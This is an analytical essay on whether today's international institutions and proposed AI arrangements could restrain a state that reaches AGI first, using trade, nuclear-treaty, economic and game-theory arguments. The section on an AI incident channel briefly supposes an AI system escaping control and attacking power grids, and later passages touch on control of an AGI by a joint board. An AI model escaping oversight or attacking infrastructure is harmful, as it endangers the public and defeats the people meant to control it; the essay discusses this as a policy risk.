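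The United States did that with its tariffs on steel and aluminium. Panels ruled against the tariffs in December 2022, and Washington appealed the next month. In 2003, by contrast, President Bush dropped his steel tariffs after losing an appeal. The American share of world output did not rise between the two disputes, so the WTO lost its influence over Washington for political reasons. Republicans and Democrats had both come to think that the rules favoured China or constrained the United States too much.

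In 2025 Trump raised tariffs on almost every country with little regard for WTO limits. The US Supreme Court stopped many of them in February 2026, because the emergency law he had used didn't authorise tariffs. He soon imposed others under different laws. The court was enforcing an American statute, so the restraint on the leading state was domestic, and only partial.

Other countries have kept more of the system. The EU, China, Japan and several dozen others have agreed to settle appeals among themselves by arbitration, and Britain joined them in 2025. That year, the WTO's director-general estimated that about 72 percent of world goods trade still took place on the WTO's basic tariff terms, down from around 80 percent. This is good evidence that the WTO still changes what other countries do, though many of them would probably keep tariffs low anyway.

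To see how far a growing leader's need for foreign markets falls, suppose that its trade with everyone else is balanced and that its exports always equal 10 percent of everyone else's output:

| Leader's share of world output | Exports as a share of leader's output | Exports as a share of everyone else's output |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 30% | 10% |
| 40% | 15% | 10% |
| 90% | 1.1% | 10% |

The first row exaggerates current US exports, which are about 11 percent of the country's output, but the trend matters more. At 40 percent of world output, the leader has at least as much trade to lose as the others do. At 90 percent, a complete break in trade would affect a tenth of everyone else's economy but only about a hundredth of the leader's, so any retaliation the WTO could authorise would do little to deter it.

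However, the value of trade is a poor measure of dependence, because some vital metals, such as gallium, are cheap. A 90 percent leader that still depended on foreign refineries would want guaranteed supplies, and would probably seek them through separate deals with the countries that owned the refineries. The WTO's rules on equal treatment might even hinder these deals, since the leader would want to reward some suppliers and punish others.

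### Nuclear treaties and mutual vulnerability

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) allows the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China to have nuclear weapons, though they promise to negotiate towards disarmament. The other parties promise not to acquire any. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check whether those parties are complying, and the agency's board can report violations to the Security Council. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Any party may leave on three months' notice.

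The NPT requires very little of a leading state that already has nuclear weapons. It also helps that state by restricting the spread of nuclear weapons, which are the best protection weaker states can have against it. The United States or China would probably support the treaty more strongly with 90 percent of world output than it does today.

Followers might lose interest in the NPT if they came to want their own nuclear weapons. American allies might still trust American protection at 40 percent, but at 90 percent they might also fear the United States more than any other state. The NPT's future would then depend on whether the leader could reassure non-nuclear states or was prepared to attack those that left the treaty.

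Recent events in Iran show how force can damage inspection. The IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations on 12 June 2025. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency, which could no longer verify where Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium was. An AGI leader with better satellites and spies would need inspectors less, but satellites can't weigh uranium in an underground tunnel. The agency depends on its members for money and intelligence, and the United States pays about a quarter of its regular budget.

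Treaties between the United States and Russia have limited the nuclear weapons of even the strongest states. New START, signed in 2010, capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. At market exchange rates, the American economy was then about ten times as large as Russia's, slightly more than the nine-to-one ratio between a leader with a 90 percent share and everyone else combined. The two countries still accepted equal limits because each could destroy the other, which mattered more than their relative wealth.

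New START is the best evidence that restraint can survive a huge economic gap, but the case is quite specific. The treaty covered weapons that both sides already had in excess and could count with satellites and inspections. The United States gave up little, and Russia wanted to avoid an arms race it couldn't afford.

Even so, New START expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor, after Russia suspended its participation in 2023 during its war in Ukraine. The ratio between the US and Russian economies had not changed enough to explain this. Washington also wanted to include China, whose arsenal was growing, and China refused.

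Fearon and Pimpale disagree about whether AI could undermine deterrence, and the leader's willingness to sign a new treaty would depend on who is right. If Fearon is right, a leader with 90 percent of world output would remain vulnerable and could still gain from limits on missiles or missile defence. If Pimpale is right, the leader would refuse any limit on the interceptors and sensors that might make it safe, though followers would want those limits.

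### The new AI bodies

No international body can order a state or company to stop training an AI model. The new ones mostly study the technology or provide a place to discuss it.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel reports each year on AI's risks and opportunities, but it gives no instructions and doesn't cover military uses. The Dialogue was scheduled to meet in Geneva in July 2026 and in New York in 2027. When the General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay voted against.

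The vote shows that the strongest state can't prevent the others from setting up such a body. But the panel needs information that American companies have. Its scientists can test models on public sale, but if a leader kept its best systems secret, the scientists would be describing technology that was already out of date. That would matter more if the leader produced 90 percent of world output than if it produced 40 percent. The panel could still help followers agree on what they were facing.

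The Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law has more legal force. Countries that ratify it must make sure that AI activities respect human rights and must provide remedies when something goes wrong. It exempts national security, defence and most research. The United States signed in September 2024 but has not ratified it. Canada and Japan signed in February 2025, and China has not signed. The convention could influence how followers regulate AI at home, but it doesn't limit how powerful a leader's systems can become, and the leader need not join.

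Talks between Washington and Beijing could matter more, because both likely leaders in AGI take part. Trump and Xi discussed AI in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks, according to CNAS. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that the two teams met again shortly before the leaders' September summit. At the summit, the two sides agreed to a direct channel for reporting serious AI incidents and to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The White House said the dialogue would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

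It is unclear whether that exchange took place. On 10 November, Bessent said the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi met on 19 November. Xi called for coordination on safety risks and for AI to remain under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026).

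China's account of the meeting mentions a pledge to cooperate more on AI. But Washington had not published its own account by the next day, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough. None of this coverage mentions a separate session of the dialogue. The two countries' new Board of Trade did meet, by video on 13 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

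The rivalry continued around the talks. Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that at the regional summit in Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI. CNAS recommends AI channels with China too, but it advises Washington to prepare to steal AGI technology if China gets it first. Officials who expect the other side to steal their technology will be careful about what they share.

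The incident channel has the best chance of lasting, because it mainly requires coordination. If an AI system escaped and began attacking power grids, neither government would want the other to mistake it for an act of war. A warning would help both, whether the leader had 40 percent of world output or 90 percent. A government might still keep quiet about an accident that revealed a weakness, or use a false warning to cover a real attack. The channel doesn't yet have the record of honest use it needs before anyone relies on it in a crisis.

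### The three tests at 40 and 90 percent

These judgements assume that the leader is the United States or China, except in the second row, and that it remains vulnerable to nuclear attack:

| Institution | Changes the leader's conduct at 40% of world output? | At 90%? | Changes what others do? | Supplies something states still need? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council, leader has a veto | A little, when it wants troops or money | Hardly | Yes, when the permanent members agree | Mandates, peacekeeping, a place to talk |
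| Security Council, leader has no veto | Possibly, through sanctions | Only if it depends on imports | Yes | The same |
| IMF and World Bank | A little; the leader mostly shapes them | Hardly | Yes, through loan conditions | Emergency loans, for followers |
| WTO | Some, if others retaliate together | Hardly | Yes, in trade with one another | Common trade rules |
| NPT and IAEA | Very little; the leader keeps its weapons | Very little | Yes, unless fear of the leader drives them out | Inspections that outsiders believe |
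| Nuclear arms limits, if renewed | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the other party | Predictability about the other side's forces |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Hardly | No | Possibly, through shared evidence | An assessment independent of the leader |
| Council of Europe convention | Only if it ratifies | Only if it ratifies | Yes, in countries that ratify | Common legal standards |
| US–China AI dialogue | Possibly, on testing and incidents | Possibly, on incidents | Little outside the two countries | Warnings in a crisis |

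## What other countries could secure before and after the breakthrough

A leader with 90 percent of world output could ignore most of today's international bodies and lose little. Other countries would have to rely on owning something the leader still wanted, or on arrangements they had made before it gained that lead.

### Owning what stays scarce

Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told 80,000 Hours in June 2026 that countries that don't build leading AI models will by default get most of the risks and few of the benefits. He is thinking mainly of "middle powers" such as Germany, Japan and South Korea. He advises them to own whatever stays scarce once thinking is abundant. Middle powers make equipment that AI depends on, including Dutch lithography machines and South Korean memory chips. They also have the factories and trial sites that turn an idea into a product. An AI might design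 a cancer drug, for example, but somebody would still have to test it on patients and manufacture it.

Leicht wants these governments to screen foreign bids for such companies, because a buyer may understand better than the seller what a robotics factory will be worth after AGI. He admits that the United States would still have more leverage. It would also have a reason to rebuild the scarce plants at home and exclude their foreign owners.

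How soon it did so would depend partly on price. Suppose a replacement plant costs 40, and buying from the foreign owner costs 10 a year more than running a plant at home. Ignoring interest, the replacement pays for itself in four years. If the owner charges only 2 a year extra, the replacement takes 20 years to pay for itself. An owner that charges less may therefore keep its advantage longer, though a leader worried about security might build the replacement even at a loss.

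A country with no such bottleneck could offer sites for data centres, since AI companies are short of computers to run their models. Leicht suggests that a country that can have a gigawatt running in one to two years should ask for access parity in return, so that any model sold in the United States is sold there too. He would sign with the companies rather than the US government, because Washington can drag in unrelated disputes, as it did when it brought food safety standards into talks on a British technology deal. A company with a data centre abroad would also have a reason to lobby Washington on its host's behalf. But companies aren't especially dependable either. OpenAI backed out of its part of the same British deal, citing copyright rules and energy prices.

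Access parity guarantees only equal treatment, so it did not help in June 2026, when Anthropic's Fable model was unavailable in every market, including the United States.

Leicht thinks the only sure protection for allied countries is to build a leading model themselves. He guesses this would cost $500 billion over four years. The EU, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce about a quarter of world output, so they would have to spend roughly half a percent of their output each year. They would also need about three million advanced chips, which the US government could stop Nvidia from selling them. Leicht doubts that any finance ministry would agree to pay. He also sees little point in a cheaper project that stays four months behind, because he worries that a four-month lead could compound into dominance.

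### Europe's two levers

Europe has the most famous bottleneck but is still badly placed. According to *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), European AI companies trail the leaders by 6 to 12 months, and Europe hosts about 5 percent of the world's AI computing.

The bottleneck is ASML's monopoly on extreme-ultraviolet chipmaking machines. The laser alone has 457,329 parts, and Nikon and Canon failed to build competing machines despite spending billions. In theory, Europe could withhold new machines or stop servicing the ones in Taiwan. Negele and colleagues give four reasons why that would be difficult:

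- ASML uses American technology, so Washington can apply its own export controls to the company.
- Europe depends on the United States for defence, cloud computing and energy.
- Squeezing China harder would invite retaliation and encourage it to develop its own machines.
- National governments issue export licences, which makes it hard for the EU to act quickly or together.

ASML's machines are so complex that they might well stay hard to replace for some years after an American breakthrough. But Europe would probably become more dependent on the United States in those years, which would make it riskier for Europe to use ASML as a threat.

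Europe also has leverage through its market of 440 million consumers, which accounts for about 17 percent of world output, according to Negele and colleagues. AI companies want revenue from those customers to help pay for training, and most of the leading ones have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. The EU's economy is now about two-thirds the size of America's. If the US economy grew by 28 percent a year and the EU's by 3 percent, the EU's would be about 8 percent the size of America's after ten years, and American companies could do without the European market much more easily.

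Negele and colleagues conclude that Europe isn't adequately prepared. They want the president of the European Commission to order a plan, ideally within six months. Even with a plan, member states would still have to agree unanimously on taxes and budgets, a requirement that once let Hungary hold up €18 billion in aid for Ukraine.

### What a ten-year delay would cost poor countries

Most poor countries have no company like ASML and no market that AI companies need, though some have minerals. *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), an essay from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, argues that poor countries would fall further behind at first, even if AI eventually made them much richer. It assumes that AI speeds up growth in the most advanced economies and that poor countries get the same boost some years later.

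One reason for the delay is that automation saves less where wages are low. A robot that costs $50,000 a year saves money if it replaces a worker in Seattle who earns $65,000, but not one in Malawi who earns $2,000. Poor countries also pay higher interest on loans for machinery, have less reliable electricity, and do more of the physical work that is hard for AI.

Latham-Proença (2026), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, turns this into a formula. Suppose AI eventually adds B to the yearly growth rate, and a poor country gets this boost D years late. After the delayed boost has fully arrived, the country's income is lower than it would have been without the delay by a factor of:

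e^(B × D)

In his central case, growth in the advanced economies rises from 2 percent to 18, so B is 0.16. With a delay of ten years, the factor is e^1.6, or almost 5. The result depends on how much of the work that people still do goes to machines:

| Share of remaining human tasks automated | Final growth in advanced economies | Income shortfall, 5-year delay | Income shortfall, 10-year delay |
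|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 18% | 2.2 times | 5.0 times |
| 75% | 12.1% | 1.7 times | 2.7 times |
| 50% | 7.7% | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |

The 18 percent comes from a theoretical scenario by Korinek and Suh, and Latham-Proença doesn't present it as a forecast. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected AI to add only about one percentage point to growth, even if AI progressed rapidly. In that case, a ten-year delay would leave incomes about a tenth lower.

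The evidence for the delay is somewhat better. Poor countries got the internet about six years after rich ones, and computers and mobile phones six to eight years after. Widespread use took longer, and smartphones took about 15 years to reach half of sub-Saharan Africa. Factory robots could easily take longer than that. The model may be too optimistic, because it assumes that every poor country eventually automates as fully as the rich ones.

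Coefficient Giving applies the central case to the 5.4 billion people in low- and middle-income countries outside China. Over 25 years, the delay costs them income worth $1.2 quadrillion today, or about 11 times the world's yearly output. Shortening it by one year would be worth $42.6 trillion. The essay converts that income into welfare and equates it with saving 115 million lives, which is not a prediction of how many people would die. The sums are so large because they assume explosive growth. Even without it, agreements that brought electricity, credit and machinery to poor countries sooner would be worth far more to them if AI succeeded than if it disappointed.

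### When racing stops being the best choice

Countries that are behind can expect better terms before anyone has built AGI than afterward, because every country still has to allow for the possibility of losing. The same uncertainty also gives countries an incentive to race. In the RAND study *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) work out when that incentive is strong enough for countries to choose racing.

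Two countries each choose between cautious and accelerated development, without knowing what the other will do. The first to build AGI gets A and the other gets B. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one races, the cautious country's chance falls to x. Racing by either country makes AGI more dangerous and costs both of them c, which covers accidents, misuse and war. Racing stops being the better choice against a cautious rival when:

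(0.5 − x)(A − B) < c

The left-hand side is what a country gains, on average, by racing while its rival holds back. To put numbers on it, suppose A is 100, B is 40 and x is 0.3. The gain is 0.2 × 60 = 12. The table gives one country's average payoff when the danger costs 5 and when it costs 20:

| What the two countries do | Payoff if c = 5 | Payoff if c = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are cautious | 70 | 70 |
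| It races and its rival is cautious | 77 | 62 |
| It is cautious and its rival races | 53 | 38 |
| Both race | 65 | 50 |

When the danger reduces each country's payoff by 5, each does better by racing whatever the other does. Both end up with 65, although they could have had 70. When the reduction is 20, a country with a cautious rival does better by being cautious too. But if it expects its rival to race, it still does better by racing, because it will suffer the damage anyway. A greater danger therefore makes an agreement possible but does not guarantee one, because each government also has to believe that the other is holding back.

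Abraham and colleagues also let the choice repeat until AGI arrives, so that a country can punish cheating. In one case, the danger is counted as a loss of 5 and there are no payoffs before AGI arrives. If a country cheats and its rival finds out after a year, both race from then on. Cheating then leaves the country worse off as long as the annual chance of AGI arriving is below about 42 percent. That limit falls to 24 percent if detection takes two years and to 10 percent if it takes five. An agreement with slow inspections might therefore hold while AGI seems distant and collapse as it approaches.

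The model treats the two countries as equals who agree about the danger, and real governments may not. If one rates the harm at 5 and the other at 20, the first will race and the second will have to follow. The model also ends when AGI arrives, so it gives the winner no reason to keep promises afterwards. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a later RAND study, Root (2026) is more pessimistic about the period before AGI arrives. In his basic game, the United States and China end up sabotaging each other, and repeating the game makes the competition worse. He too finds some room for cooperation once he adds the risk of a catastrophe that would hurt both.

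A treaty to halt work on superintelligence would be meant to keep the United States and China cautious permanently. Leicht doubts that the United States would sign, because it has bet more heavily than China on reaching AGI, and a pause would give China time to catch up in chipmaking. He also thinks a ban on "superintelligence" is too vague to enforce. He would prefer to ban closed loops in which AI systems improve their successors without human involvement, because governments could hardly monitor such a process.

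If a treaty to halt AGI development worked, no country would reach the point of not needing the others. But if a country secretly broke the treaty and built AGI, there might be nobody left who could enforce it. Such a treaty therefore depends even more than most on catching violations early.

### A cartel of leading states and companies

In their chapter of Kreps and colleagues, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that a treaty limiting AI itself would fail because inspections strict enough to catch cheating would expose secrets that no government wants to share. An inspector can visit a nuclear plant without learning much about the country's tanks and aircraft. But military and civilian AI look almost the same, and a state may use both throughout its forces and industry. Vaynman and Volpe call this situation a "dead zone" for arms control.

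One proposal is an "AI cartel" in which the leading states and companies agree on ways to keep military AI recognisable. Members might run it on special hardware, keep it off civilian networks, and give it digital watermarks that auditors could check. Outsiders would have to adopt the same standards if they wanted military AI or security guarantees from members. The Nuclear Suppliers Group already does something similar by requiring safeguards from countries that buy civilian nuclear technology.

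Companies could have commercial reasons to join. American chemical manufacturers accepted the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because staying outside it could have cost them $600 million a year. Sellers of certified timber can charge higher prices. AI companies might similarly accept some rules to keep governments as customers.

The watermarks are of limited use because a state building a secret weapon would leave them off. Auditors would still have to look for unmarked systems, so much of the original problem would remain.

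The cartel also needs its members to be closely matched rivals. Vaynman and Volpe assume that the major powers will reach each milestone at about the same time. They accept that no country would join if the first to build AGI could use it to eliminate its adversaries, or if a cheater could hide a large advantage for long. So the cartel probably wouldn't bind a leader that had moved far ahead. That leader might still maintain the cartel, because its rules would restrict everyone else.

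### A joint project that could become a world government

Several countries could build one AI system together, rather than each keeping its own as in a cartel. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that the first AGI project, whoever runs it, might turn into a world government without anyone planning it.

The builders have to decide whom the AGI obeys when its instructions are unclear, and the obvious choice is the project's governing board. If the AGI then quickly improved itself into superintelligence, the board might be able to automate almost the entire economy, disarm other countries and stop anyone from building a rival. The board could choose to give power back, but nobody could force it to. This scenario requires an intelligence explosion that is fast, long and concentrated in one project. Forethought says the evidence can't rule out such an explosion, and describes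 its advice for this case as weakly held.

The proposal would put governments in charge rather than a company, whose board has no experience of governing a country, let alone the world. It would include several governments so that the others can resist if one becomes authoritarian. It would limit membership to democracies, partly because the United States would be unlikely to give up so much power to a body that included every country.

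Each member would have a fixed share of the votes, with larger countries getting more. Forethought wants the shares fixed because a country might otherwise win control by multiplying its population, perhaps with digital people. Fixed shares would also keep the leader from gaining votes as its output rose, which it could do under a formula like the IMF's.

Forethought also wants the arrangement to be temporary, with a binding commitment to renegotiate after some years, because people will know more by then and have AGI to help them. Renegotiation could undo the protection that fixed votes provide. If the agreement expired after AGI had made one member self-sufficient, that member could refuse to renew it except on its own terms. The other members would be safer if the old votes stayed in force until everyone had agreed on new ones, but the strongest member might then refuse to join.

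A joint project would help its members but could weaken outsiders. Countries outside a purely American project might threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment unless they got access to the model. If the Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan joined the project, the remaining outsiders could no longer make that threat, and they might be more tempted to steal the model or attack the project. Forethought therefore wants outsiders to receive major benefits and credible assurances that the project will respect their sovereignty, but it doesn't specify what would make those assurances credible.

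### Sharing the gains

A promise to share the gains can also make racing less attractive, because it narrows the gap between winning and losing. In the example where the loss from the danger is 5, racing stops being the better choice against a cautious rival if the winner has to give the loser at least 17.5 of its 100. An even split would require it to give 30. But both countries have to believe the promise. If they think there is only a 50 percent chance that the winner will keep it, a promised 30 is worth 15 and they still race. For an even split to remove the advantage of racing, they would have to put that chance at about 58 percent or higher.

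Before the breakthrough, two evenly matched countries could both gain from such a promise, because neither knows which of them will have to keep it. Afterwards, only the loser has a selfish reason to want it. If one country is already well ahead, it may refuse from the start.

A promise to poorer countries has a similar problem, because the money would become useful at about the time the leading country stopped needing anyone's consent. Suppose a leading country with an annual output of $25 trillion promises half a percent of it each year to the 5.4 billion people in Coefficient Giving's comparison. Each person would get about $23 in the first year. After ten years of 28 percent annual growth, the same half percent would be worth $273 each, or more than 6 percent of their average income today.

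The leader might still pay such a small share, but a later government that lost interest could just stop paying. Companies could make a similar promise through a windfall clause, which commits them to give away part of their profits above some very high level. A court could enforce that clause, unless the government changed the law.

### What a leader would have to break

Karl Mueller, writing in Kreps and colleagues, notes that rewards between rivals work best when they are continuous, depend on good behaviour, and leave little incentive to back out. A promise of future aid meets few of these conditions, because the leader gets what it wants before it has to deliver the aid. Arrangements already operating before the breakthrough have an advantage, because the leader would have to act to end them.

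The simplest thing other governments could secure is shares in AI companies. If they owned 5 percent of the leader's AI industry, and its profits came to 20 percent of the leader's output, they would receive 1 percent of that output every year without having to ask for aid. The leader could tax foreign owners heavily, issue new shares to dilute theirs, or seize their shares. Doing so might frighten other investors, and a tax on all shareholders would also hit the leader's own pension funds. But a leader that could finance its own growth wouldn't care much about foreign investors, and a tax on foreigners alone would spare its voters. In 2022 Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, which shows that a country holding foreign-owned assets can block the owner's access even when the sums are large.

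Data centres on a partner's territory are harder to take back. If the leader broke its side of the deal, the host could cut off the electricity. The leader would have to replace the lost computers, and how long that took would depend on how fast it was building new ones:

| Share of the leader's computing abroad | Time to replace it, if capacity doubles every year | If it doubles every four years |
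|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 months | 7 months |
| 20% | 4 months | 15 months |
| 40% | 9 months | 3 years |

These figures assume that the leader keeps building at the same pace after the break. They suggest that foreign sites would restrain it most in the early years, when power plants and chip factories were still slow to build. The leader could retaliate by withholding its AI, as it could over foreign-owned factories. It would also worry about theft, so it might run only older models abroad. A host should therefore care about which models run on its soil as well as how many chips it hosts.

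Inspection is easier for the leader to end, because it can send the inspectors home, and they have no power to stop anything themselves. But inspection makes it harder for the leader to break the rules unnoticed, since expelling inspectors would alert other states that something may be wrong. That warning is valuable while other states can still respond, for example by withholding parts or starting their own crash programmes, but much less so once the leader can ignore whatever they do. A permanent monitoring system inside data centres might give an earlier warning than occasional visits, but the leader could switch it off too.

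Joint control of the AGI itself would constrain the leader most, if it worked. Partners could divide the digital keys so that nobody could start the system without the consent of several governments. They could also train it to obey a joint board instead of the country where it runs. The host government might still seize the building, force the engineers to hand over the model, and retrain it to obey new orders, but it would risk damaging the system or being discovered by its partners before it finished. The United States faced no such risk when it ended Britain's share in the atomic bomb project by law in 1946, because the plants and finished weapons were all on American soil.

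Partners would be in a much better position if each kept a full copy of the model and enough computers to run it. The leader could still expel them from the project, but it couldn't take back the copies or the computers, and it would no longer have a monopoly. Each extra copy also gives spies another chance to steal the model, which is a serious reason for the leader to refuse to share it. A copy also loses value as the leader builds better versions. An expelled partner could stay nearly level for years if AI improved slowly after the breakthrough, but its copy would soon be obsolete if AI improved as fast as Kokotajlo expects.
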